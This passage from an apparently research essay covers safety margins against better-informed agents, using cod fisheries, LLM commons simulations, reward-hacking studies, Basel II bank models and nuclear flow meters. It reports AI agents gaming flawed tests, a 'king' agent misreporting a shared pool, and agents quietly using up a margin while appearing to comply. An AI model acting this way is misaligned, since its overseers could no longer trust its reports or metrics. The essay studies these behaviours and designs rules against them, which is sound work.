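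Scientists disagree about why. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* proposes that cod formed a small, constant number of dense groups, which drew in fish from the thinner waters around them. Boats could then deplete the whole stock by fishing a few places where catches stayed high. The paper finds no southward shift to explain the decline, and attributes the collapse to overfishing alone. In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) reply that the cod did move south in the early 1990s, and that the change was not an artifact of boats fishing out one local population after another. Colder water and a shortage of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, may have driven the cod out of the north.

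Under either explanation, catch rates stop tracking the size of the stock. This is an extremal Goodhart effect. Catch rates may have been a reasonable guide while the cod were widespread, but they failed when the stock was small and concentrated, which was when accuracy mattered most.

Cod in the Gulf of Maine later gathered in much the same way around sand lance, another small fish they eat. One square of 260 km², about half a percent of the stock's area, provided 12% of the landings in 2005 and 45% in 2010. Landings per unit of effort rose as the boats concentrated there.

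The northern cod fleet is only a partial analogy for a better-informed agent. The crews went where the fish were, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they knew the true size of the stock or were trying to mislead the assessment. They also fished one stock with a growing error, rather than choosing among 100 stocks with independent errors. But the case does show that an agent can distort a metric by choosing where to act, even without knowing that the metric is wrong. This applies most directly when the agent's own activity supplies the data, as it would if overseers judged an AI system by its results on tasks it had selected. An agent that understood the error could distort the metric deliberately and, unlike the cod fleet, stop just before the collapse.

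## What AI agents have done near resource limits and under flawed measures

No published experiment appears to have given an AI agent better knowledge of a collapse threshold than its overseer has and then measured how much of the margin the agent used up. The nearest evidence comes from simulations in which language models share a resource that can collapse, and from studies of AI systems that optimize for a flawed score.

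### A lake that doubles

The best-known simulation is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five agents, each a copy of the same language model, share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish for 12 months. Every month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the lake collapses and nobody can catch any more fish.

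The safe harvest is half the stock. If the agents catch 50 tonnes out of 100, the other 50 double and the lake is full again. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month, or 120 over the year.

In 2024, only the largest models, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, kept the fish from running out for all 12 months of the fishing game. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with three to five runs per model and got the same result. Of the models it added, DeepSeek-V3 also lasted the full 12 months. The other nine models it tested emptied the lake within a month or two, usually because they took too much in the first month, before they could talk. These models are all old now, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

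Lack of information doesn't explain the failures well, because the instructions described how the lake works. Curvo and colleagues also gave the models a mathematically equivalent game in which housemates must clear rubbish before it makes their home unlivable. Most of the models that had emptied the lake lasted the full 12 months in the house.

Adding one sentence, which said that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit, also made a large difference. With this sentence, GPT-4o-mini went from collapse in the first month to a perfect score. GPT-4o had survived without it by catching only 59% of the safe amount, and now caught 97%. So the sentence curbed GPT-4o-mini's overfishing and led GPT-4o to fish closer to the limit. Fishing closer to the limit was an improvement in GovSim because the lake has no bad years to prepare for. But the sentence both gave an exact number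 and prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, so we can't tell which changed their behaviour.

GovSim also gives agents little reason to go near the collapse threshold. If they fish the lake down to 5 tonnes every month, they catch only 5 tonnes a month, compared with 50 if they leave 50 in the lake. Even a selfish group with perfect knowledge would do best to stay 45 tonnes above the threshold until the last month. In the earlier 100-unit example, by contrast, the agent gains from every unit it draws, down to the floor.

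### When the lake shrinks

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the same fishery harsher. The five agents each need 7 units of fish per round, or 35 in total, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. In some versions the lake's capacity stays at 100, which allows a harvest of 50. In others it declines to 65 or 56, which eventually allows only 32.5 or 28. Some groups could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and have them enforced automatically.

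The study used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each, so every figure below covers 40 runs.

| Capacity of the lake | Lasted 12 rounds without starvation, no laws | Same, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declines to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Declines to 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement at full capacity may be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect of scarcity is much clearer. When capacity declined to 65, the lake could still feed everyone through all 12 rounds, but only if the agents saved enough of the early surplus, and hardly any group did.

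At 56, the lake could not feed all five agents. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but usually voted them down. When Rehm gave these groups a shared treasury of 100 units at the start, survival without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five members remained in ten of the eleven successful runs. The treasury served as a safety margin that the agents did not have to set aside themselves. Letting the models reason for longer raised survival by the same amount, but all eleven of those successes involved removing members.

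### A king who knows the true stock

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), a study of unequal power, comes closer to the problem of private knowledge. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. What they leave doubles each round, to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the basic game, all four choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the unequal games, one agent moves last and sees what the others took. That agent is either a "boss", who still has the $30 limit, or a "king", who may take everything that is left.

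In the last version, before the others choose, the king also sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure, which may be false. The other three see only the announcement.

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs per game. Compared with the game among equals, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport the pool. The results for six of the models show how much they differed:

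| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Most of the damage came from the king's right to take everything. Private information made less difference, and its effect varied by model. GPT-4o's king took 30% of the remaining pool per round when it couldn't misreport and 48% when it could. For o3, the share fell from 42% to 21%, and the pool lasted slightly longer on average. With only five runs per game, either change could be due to chance.

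The kings also used their information poorly. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves, so a king who takes the whole pool in the first round earns at most 40. GPT-4o-mini's agents earned about 258 each in the game among equals. Yet GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. The same model picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate quiz, but it didn't do so as king.

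This is the closest of the simulations to a better-informed agent, but it differs from the problem in three ways. The king knows more than the other players about the state, but everyone knows the threshold. The players it hides its knowledge from also want the money, while an overseer would want to protect the pool. There is also no floor that the king could use its knowledge to get around.

### An energy reserve without a visible limit

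The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had less information. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 ran households that shared an energy reserve. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going, could not communicate with the others, and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds. It saw how full the reserve was and how much renewal to expect, but not the level at which the reserve renewed itself fastest.

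The households together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The researchers varied the fastest possible renewal from 13.75 kWh to 9.17 kWh, with ten runs per model at each setting. When renewal could match demand, the agents kept the reserve at a healthy level. At 9.17 kWh, they drained it almost completely in 29 of the 30 runs.

This resembles the earlier fleet that takes slightly more each year than its stock can replace. The shortfall was only 1.83 kWh per round, or about 0.46 kWh per household. Each household needed 10 kWh a night, so cutting use by less than 5% would have kept the reserve steady, ignoring wear on the storage. The prompt also warned the agents that heavy use could reduce later capacity.

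Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested households would act depending on how much weight they gave the future. Patient households would preserve the reserve, while impatient ones would drain it much as the models did. The researchers don't claim that the models were impatient, since poor planning or a weak grasp of how the reserve renews could produce the same behavior. More reasoning helped Gemini a lot but not GPT or Grok. Unlike the conservation policy that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained, these models had no earlier simulated collapses to learn from.

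An overseer with the equations would have known more than these agents, whereas the problem with floors is that the agent knows more than its overseer. In the other simulations, the agents generally knew the rules and still took too much. These results are therefore mainly evidence about restraint and coordination. They don't show what a restrained agent would do if it knew more than its overseer, and more recent models may behave differently.

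### Do abler systems exploit flawed scores more?

When a system exploits a flaw in its score, this is a Goodhart effect. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents tended to exploit errors in their rewards more, sometimes with a sudden shift in behaviour. If this holds generally, a floor that works for today's agents may fail for more capable ones.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect this. As training continues, a powerful model finds more unusual answers, for which the score is less reliable (the extremal effect again). The survey also cites evidence that larger models flatter users more because they are better at guessing what users believe.

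Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to solve programming problems but based the reward on an incomplete set of tests with known flaws. They used a complete set, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. By the end of training, the share of hacks was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

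They describe this as a threshold in scale. That may be so, but three sizes can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise.

The larger model learned about the flaws before it regularly used them. At intervals, the researchers showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass while failing the real task. The model began to give good answers to the last question around training step 103, but sustained hacking started only around step 164.

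In another run, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with an accurate one. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the original reward's flaws almost as well as before. When the flawed reward returned, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps. The model's behaviour had looked nearly honest while the reward was accurate. A rule-maker who tests an agent only where the metric is accurate could be misled in the same way.

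*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to point in the opposite direction. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that checks whether the features work together. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though even the best had some gap.

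Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but part of it may be ordinary failure. A weak model that honestly tries to build a database may get each feature working but fail to make them work together. The gap also grew with task size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it was about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in code size. Either explanation could account for this growth, since larger programs are harder to build and also offer more chances to cheat.

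### Why the results differ

Ability helps a system to do the real task as well as to find flaws. Suppose a model solves a share h of its tasks honestly and, whenever it can't, finds a flaw with probability e. It then exploits the score in a share

(1 − h) × e

of its tasks. With invented numbers, a weak model with h = 0.1 and e = 0.1 exploits 9% of tasks. A middling one with h = 0.5 and e = 0.8 exploits 40%, and a very strong one with h = 0.95 and e = 1 exploits only 5%. Studies of small models could then find that exploitation rises with ability, while studies of large ones find that it falls.

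But this only works if the system prefers the honest solution whenever it has one, and training can remove that preference. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model stopped solving problems it could once solve: its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while its score on the flawed tests continued to rise to 86%. Beigi and colleagues trained their models directly on the flawed reward, while the SpecBench agents only used the visible tests to revise their work. Even so, giving the SpecBench agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

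The more encouraging SpecBench result may not help much with a floor. A better programmer can pass every test by writing a good program, so it doesn't need to exploit flaws in the tests. Once a fishing fleet reaches the floor, more skill can make each trip cheaper, but any further catch has to come out of the margin, so the fleet still has a reason to exploit the metric however skilled it is.

### A direct test

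Researchers could test the claim with the stock of 100 units and a single agent, to rule out coordination effects. In each run, a simulator samples the true threshold from a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The agent earns a point for every unit it takes and loses many points if the stock collapses.

In the control runs, the agent has only the rule-maker's information. In the treatment runs, it also gets a private report that reduces its standard error from 10 to 2. The control agents get a report of the same length with no new information, because a longer prompt alone might change an agent's behaviour. Both groups face the same true thresholds.

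The main outcome is the buffer, which the simulator can calculate exactly. The researchers would also record whether the metric showed that the agent was complying.

The experiment should include more than one kind of rule, because better knowledge shouldn't always matter. If no agent accepts more than a 5% risk of collapse by its own estimate, the earlier calculations predict these stopping points:

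| Rule | Control agent stops at | Better-informed agent stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor, accurate metric | 56.45 | 56.45, or higher in about 9% of runs |
| Own-belief rule, accurate metric | 56.45 | 43.29 on average |
| Fixed floor, 15 units in a bay that the metric misses | 56.45, with the bay untouched | Below 56.45 in about 91% of runs, and at 41.45 in about 43% |

In the version with the bay, both agents know that nobody surveys it, but only the better-informed one can tell when fishing there is fairly safe. This version most directly tests whether an agent uses up the margin while appearing to comply.

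The experiment could be small. Under the own-belief rule, the average buffer should be 13.16 units smaller in the treatment runs, a difference of nearly six standard errors with 20 treatment runs and 20 control runs. Collapses alone would be a poor measure, since both agents accept the same 5% risk. But if the simulator removed 8 units after the agent stopped, like the bad year in the earlier example, there should be far more collapses in the treatment runs.

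Real models may not follow these predictions. A cautious one might leave fish it could safely take, as GPT-4o did in GovSim, and a careless one might ignore the report. Researchers should also test copies trained for many rounds to earn points, because a model that acts only on instructions may not yet have learned to use what it knows. If the trained, better-informed agents still left buffers as large as the controls did, that would be good evidence against the claim, at least for those models.

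## Banks and reactors that were allowed to use better information

Nobody seems to have run this test, but regulators in two industries have let better-informed companies reduce a margin. From 2007, the international Basel II agreement let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they needed. In the United States, a rule change in 2000 let nuclear plants run at slightly higher power if they could measure it more accurately. Some margins in both industries ended up smaller than the regulators intended. Banks understated risk most where doing so reduced their required capital the most, and several nuclear plants relied on a meter that was wrong.

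### How Basel II used banks' estimates

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, as opposed to the money it has borrowed from depositors and others. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse year. But deposit insurance and government rescues pass some of a bank's losses to the public, which gives banks a reason to hold less capital than would be best for everyone else. The rules therefore set a minimum:

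capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 requires €8 of capital. A very safe company and a shaky one require the same amount, which tempts banks to lend to the shaky one at a higher interest rate. Basel II allowed a bank to instead estimate the probability that a company would default within a year (the PD), which a formula would convert into a risk weight.

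The formula first calculates what share of similar companies would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √R) / √(1 − R))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and R measures how strongly companies' fortunes move together. Regulators fixed R, which is about 0.22 for a company with a PD of 0.38%. About 8.3% of such companies would default in the very bad year. The simpler version of the rules assumes that the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan. The formula then subtracts the losses expected in an average year, adjusts for the length of the loan, and applies a general scaling factor, giving a capital requirement of €5.19 for a loan of €100.

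Basel II was therefore close to an own-belief rule with a tolerance of 0.1% a year. Regulators chose the tolerance and the formula, and each bank supplied the estimate. Banks needed supervisors' approval for their models, but supervisors could see only what a bank reported, which might differ from what it believed.

### The same company at two banks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, 2022) studied how this worked in Germany, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 large ones adopted internal models. They moved their loans to the new approach gradually, because supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. From 2008 to 2012, these banks reported probabilities of default (PDs) for loans under both the old and new approaches, but the PDs affected required capital only for the loans that had moved.

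Suppose a company borrows from two of these banks, and only one of them has moved its loan. Both banks are estimating the probability that the company defaults within a year, so their PDs should be similar. Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year and found that PDs were 22–29% lower where they counted towards capital requirements. The result held when they also controlled for differences between banks.

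The median PD was 0.38%. If this was 22–29% too low, the correct figure was 0.49–0.54%, and the required capital for a €100 loan should have been €5.85–6.09 instead of €5.19. The low estimates would have cut required capital by about 11–15%. The effect on capital is smaller than the effect on the PD because the formula's curve flattens as the PD rises.

The averages for all the loans of these 45 banks point the same way:

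| | Standard approach | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average risk weight, using the internal-model formula for both | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The financial crisis doesn't explain this well. Banks base PDs on past data, so we would expect them to underestimate defaults in a downturn. But the PDs for loans under internal models were too low in every year, including during the recovery. The same banks' PDs for other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

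The internal models were better than the models for the other loans at telling which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers well and still give all of them a probability of default (PD) that is too low, and the capital formula depends on the PD itself.

### €34.7 billion

Behn and colleagues also estimated how much capital the banks would have needed if the formula had used actual default rates. They sorted the loans covered by internal models into four equal groups by reported probability of default.

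| Reported PD | Actual defaults compared with reported PDs | Capital per €100, using reported PDs | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Counting only the unsecured part of the loans, the total requirement would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%. This is much larger than 12.5–17.5%, partly because it is based on comparing the PDs with actual defaults instead of another bank's estimates. It also gives more weight to the safest-looking loans, which were larger, had less collateral, and account for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion.

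Some of that €24.4 billion might have appeared even if every bank had been honest. Sorting loans by reported PD puts many accidentally low estimates in the lowest group, which is the regressional Goodhart effect again. But honest errors should also put accidentally high estimates in the top group, so fewer of those companies should default than the banks predicted. Defaults were higher than predicted in all four groups, so there must have been a general bias as well.

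### Whether the banks knew

The interest rates suggest that they did. Banks charged more for loans under internal models, even when lending to the same company in the same year. A bank that really thought a borrower was safer would have had little reason to charge it more. But the register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts. They could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations, about 4% of the total. The inferred rates closely matched the actual ones in a small sample that the researchers could check.

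The bias was also larger at banks that stood to gain more from it. Among loans under internal models, banks with less capital and banks that depended more on interest income reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year. Bank size didn't fit this pattern, since the larger of the 45 banks understated PDs less, but Behn and colleagues had no firm prediction about size because large banks have other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

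Banks' estimated probabilities of default for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed. The bias was larger for new loans. Banks underestimated default rates for loans issued in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans issued in the year before. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's management, once these raised the capital requirement.

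Behn and colleagues think that the banks "optimized" their requirements, but they don't accuse them of outright fraud. They discuss several other explanations:

- **A winner's curse.** The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may be the one that wins its business. This would produce a bias in new loans without any dishonesty, much like the optimizer's curse. It probably happened to some extent, but it doesn't explain the higher interest rates.
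- **Choosing which models to submit.** Banks may have pushed for early approval of models that were too optimistic. This fits poorly with the finding that the bias came mostly from new loans.
- **Rigid rules.** Banks had to keep using approved models, and might have corrected them if they had been free to. But banks that used the more advanced version of the rules, which left more of the inputs to them, had lower risk weights and higher losses.
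- **Deliberate tolerance.** Supervisors may have accepted the low PDs to encourage banks to adopt the new approach. Regulators' later speeches and reforms suggest that they were surprised and unhappy.

Supervisors could have missed the problem without being careless or too close to the banks. Suppose a portfolio contains 100 loans with a reported PD of 0.06% and a true default rate of 0.53%, as in the safest-looking group. If defaults are independent, there is a 59% chance that none defaults in a given year, so the supervisor would usually see nothing wrong. Behn and colleagues looked at hundreds of thousands of loans together, while supervisors assessed models one at a time and didn't see interest rates.

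Banks with internal models paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders during this period, so that money was not available to cover losses. This weakens the argument that the higher interest made up for the missing capital. These banks also expanded their lending by about 9% compared with other banks, which may have benefited some borrowers. Behn and colleagues don't try to judge whether the reform did more harm than good.

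### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes these agreements, raised the lowest PD that banks may use and gave them less freedom in how they estimate it. It also introduced an *output floor*, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's requirement. Once fully in force, it works like this:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal models) and (72.5% × standard approach)

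For an unsecured loan of €100 to an unrated company, 72.5% of the standard requirement is €5.80. If a bank made only loans like those in the safest-looking German group, the floor would raise its requirement from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to the bank as a whole. A bank with half its loans in that group and half in the riskiest one would need an average of €7.70 under its own models, so the floor would have no effect.

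The European Union is phasing in the floor under a timetable it adopted in 2024. The percentage is 55% in 2026, which makes the floor for the same €100 loan €4.40. The percentage rises to 72.5% in 2030.

As a temporary exception, until the end of 2032, EU banks may calculate the floor with a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if they estimate its PD at no more than 0.5%. That lowers the 2026 figure to €2.86. The exception depends on the same kind of estimate that the floor is supposed to guard against. In the German study, more than half the loans under internal models had a reported PD below 0.5%.

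### Two per cent of a reactor's power

A nuclear plant's licence limits how much heat its reactor may produce. This limit is a ceiling rather than a floor, but its margin works the same way. Operators calculate the heat from several measurements, most importantly the flow of feedwater, the water the plant turns into steam. If the flow meter reads 1% too low, the reactor produces about 1% more heat than the operators think.

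Since 1974, US rules have required plants to analyse what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. Most plants had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident began. Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, reported that the records from 1974 gave no clear basis for the extra 2%. The original wording, "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", suggested that it might cover more than measurement error, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that it apparently did not.

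In 2000 the NRC therefore allowed plants to assume less than 102% if they could show that their measurements were more accurate. A plant could then ask for a higher licensed limit without changing the power assumed in the accident analysis. With a measurement error of u,

new limit = old limit × 1.02 / (1 + u)

A measurement error of 0.5% allows a power increase of about 1.5%. The NRC calls this a "measurement uncertainty recapture" uprate, and it is always less than 2%, according to the NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002). Ennis (2017) informed the plant's owner in *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* that each reactor's limit would rise from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat. If the analysis still assumed 102% of the old limit, or 4,030 megawatts, the new limit left about 0.35% for measurement error.

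As in the earlier calculations, a smaller error allowed a smaller margin. If the 2% margin had been protecting against something other than measurement error, plants gave up that protection too. Travers answered that the accident analysis contained many other cautious assumptions. For example, it added 20% to the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown, and assumed that the most damaging single failure of the cooling equipment would occur.

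### Recovering lost output

Plants also used the new meters to recover lost output without changing their licence. Most measured feedwater flow with a *venturi*, a narrowed section of pipe in which the drop in pressure indicates the flow. Deposits can build up in a venturi and make it read too high, so operators think the reactor is at its limit when it is below it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, plants could lose 0.5–3.0% of their output this way, often without noticing.

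An ultrasonic meter doesn't have this problem, so operators could use one to correct the venturi:

correction factor = ultrasonic reading / venturi reading

If the factor was 0.98, the true flow was 2% lower than the venturi showed, and operators could raise power by about 2% to get back to the limit. The NRC (2007) explained in a notice to plant operators that this "power recovery" left the full 2% margin in the accident analysis and didn't require the agency's review, unlike an uprate, which required a change to the licence.

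In March 2000, the NRC approved Crossflow, a flow meter sold by Westinghouse, as capable of an error of 0.5% or less. It sends two ultrasonic beams across a pipe and measures how long swirls in the water take to travel from one beam to the other. By 2004, 30 US reactors were using it, 17 for recovery and 13 for uprates, according to the NRC's *Overpower Issues with Ultrasonic Flow Measurement (UFM)* (2004).

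### Byron

Byron, a two-reactor plant in Illinois, used Crossflow for recovery. Noise from the plant's equipment and pipes contaminated the signal, so the swirls seemed to move more slowly than they did. The meter therefore read too low, and operators raised the power too far.

In August 2003 the plant reported that Unit 1 had potentially exceeded its power limit by about 1.5% and Unit 2 by about 0.6%, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003). These estimates were too low. The inspection finding quoted in King's *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info* (2006) gives maximum levels of 102.62% of the limit for Unit 1 and 101.88% for Unit 2, for periods between May 2000 and August 2003. The limit was 3,586.6 megawatts, so Unit 1 exceeded it by at most 94 megawatts and Unit 2 by at most 67.

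Engineers found the error by installing another Crossflow meter on the main pipe that feeds four smaller pipes. Its reading didn't match the total from the meters on the smaller pipes. Before that, the correction factor at the affected plants had changed by up to 1% between calibrations, when Westinghouse expected changes of less than about 0.3%. The inspectors concluded that the operator had missed several chances to discover the problem.

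They also rated the finding as having very low safety significance because the metal tubes around the fuel were not damaged. Unit 1 had exceeded even the 102% that the accident rule required plants to assume, but other cautious assumptions made up for this. The NRC said such small excesses only slightly affected the consequences of an accident, because a margin remained between the calculated results and the safety criteria.

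Westinghouse at first believed the problem was unique to Byron and its sister plant Braidwood. But in September 2005 Calvert Cliffs, a plant in Maryland, also turned out to have exceeded its limit. By June 2007 the meter had led to excess power at six plants, according to the NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007). An NRC press release (2007) put the excess at about 2.5%.

The regulator was slow to act. According to the chronology in the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, staff had concluded by January 2003 that Byron and Braidwood were running above their limits, seven months before the plants began to reduce power. In a memo (NRC, 2006), staff recommended withdrawing approval of the Crossflow meter, and in September 2007 the agency suspended approval for new uses. Plants already using the meter could continue if they made sure it worked properly. The agency's main objections were that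 laboratory calibration might not hold in a plant, and that nobody regularly checked the installed meters against a national standard. The agency also re-examined Caldon's competing ultrasonic meter and found it sound.

The cases that the NRC described in 2007 came from plants using the meter for recovery. The same error would have mattered more after an uprate, as this example with a meter that understates power by 2.62% shows:

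| Percentage of the original limit | Recovery | Uprate of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed limit | 100 | 101.5 |
| Power assumed in the accident analysis | 102 | 102 |
| Actual power when the meter shows the limit | 102.6 | 104.2 |
| Excess over the accident analysis | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Uprates had some protection that recovery lacked, because the NRC reviewed an error calculation for each plant. But those calculations relied on the approved method, which the agency later found inadequate. If we read the claimed 0.5% as a 95% bound, an error of 2.62% is about ten standard errors, so a flaw in the method is far more likely than bad luck, as with the revised northern cod estimate.

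### Slanted estimates and a faulty meter

Nothing in the NRC's documents suggests that Byron's operators knew the meter was wrong; they believed they were at 100% power. If the interest rates are a good guide, the banks knew that their reports understated the risk of some borrowers. A check that asked staff for their honest opinion would therefore have missed the error at Byron, but it might have revealed a lot at the banks.

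The two kinds of error can be hard to separate, because incentives can also affect honest mistakes. Westinghouse said noise could make the meter read too high or too low. A reading that is too high reduces a plant's electricity output, so its owner has a reason to investigate, while a reading that is too low looks like recovered output. Even if the noise was equally likely to push readings either way, the errors that went uncorrected for years would tend to be the profitable ones. This is a conjecture about Byron, but it would help to explain the missed warnings.

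In both cases, regulators approved a method that later performed worse than they expected. Bank supervisors judged the models on loans from before the reform, and the reform then changed how banks made and rated new loans. This is a causal Goodhart effect, which the example with 100 fish stocks didn't include. Behn and colleagues therefore doubt that supervisors could eliminate the problem by supplying the models, since banks would adapt to those too. The NRC made the simpler mistake of relying on calibration in a laboratory, where the pipes were quieter.

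Neither limit is a collapse threshold. A bank doesn't fail as soon as its capital drops below the required amount, and a reactor isn't damaged at 102.62% of its licensed power. Behn and colleagues show that banks had less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended, but not that any bank failed as a result. These cases are good evidence that margins shrink when the party that gains from a smaller margin supplies the estimate, but they provide little evidence about how often this ends in collapse.

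The bank and reactor cases also involve errors that people could correct. Byron's operators reduced its power once they learned of the error, and a bank can rebuild its capital by keeping its profits or selling shares. A fish stock below its threshold, by contrast, keeps shrinking even if fishing stops.

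## Setting limits that hold against a better-informed agent

The banks and nuclear plants gained from the estimates that reduced their margins, and regulators couldn't easily check those estimates. A rule-maker who expects this can widen the margin, accept the agent's evidence only when it points to danger, restrict the agent's choices, change how the agent makes decisions, or measure the system again. Only some of these designs work if the agent lies.

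### A margin for every option

In the example with 100 stocks, where the metric has a standard error of 10, the usual margin of 16.45 fails because the agent can pick the stock with the largest error. The rule-maker can instead choose a margin that will probably be large enough for all 100 stocks at once. The simplest method, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the tolerance by the number of options:

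5% / 100 = 0.05%

If the errors are normally distributed, a tolerance of 0.05% per stock requires a margin of 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.645. This doubles the margin to 32.9 and raises the floor to 72.9. The chance that the metric overstates any stock by more than 32.9 is then at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%. The chance of any collapse therefore stays at or below 5% whichever stocks the agent chooses and whatever its reasons, even if it fishes all of them and the errors are correlated.

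The correction reduces the permitted catch from 43.55 to 27.1 units, even for fleets that know nothing about the errors. But the margin grows slowly with the number of options, from 44.2 for 10,000 stocks to 53.3 for a million, so a rule-maker who isn't sure how many options there are can guess high without making the margin much larger.

The correction restricts fishing much more if large errors are common. With the heavy-tailed Student's t errors used earlier, the margin for 100 stocks is 74.6, which puts the floor at 114.6 and bans fishing altogether. The correction depends on errors that occur once in 2,000 surveys, so the rule-maker will rarely know which distribution is right.

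The agent may also have options that nobody counted. If it can choose the month as well as the stock, there are 1,200 options and the margin should be 39.3. If it can empty a bay that nobody surveys, a margin calculated from survey errors doesn't cover that loss.

The rule-maker can avoid a larger margin if it assigns each fleet a stock by lottery instead of letting the fleet choose. The fleet's knowledge then can't affect which error it gets, so a margin of 16.45 is enough again. But the fleet must not be able to refuse its stock and draw again, or it could wait for one that the metric overstates.

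### A floor that the agent can only raise

Now suppose that the metric is accurate and the threshold is uncertain, with a σ of 10 for the rule-maker and 2 for the agent. Under an own-belief rule, the agent uses its knowledge mostly to go lower. The rule-maker can allow only the opposite:

stopping point = the larger of 56.45 and (agent's estimate + 1.645 × 2)

This rule cut the risk of collapse from 5% to about 0.5% in the earlier example. It reduces the average catch by only 0.41 units, because the agent stops early in 9% of cases and then leaves about 4.5 extra units. To reach the same risk without using the agent's knowledge, the rule-maker would have to raise the floor to about 65.6 in every case, which would reduce the catch by 9.2 units.

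The rule also limits the damage from bad information. The overconfident agent described earlier ran a 29% risk of collapse under an own-belief rule. Under the raise-only rule, the risk can't exceed 5% even if the agent lies, because the agent never goes below the original floor.

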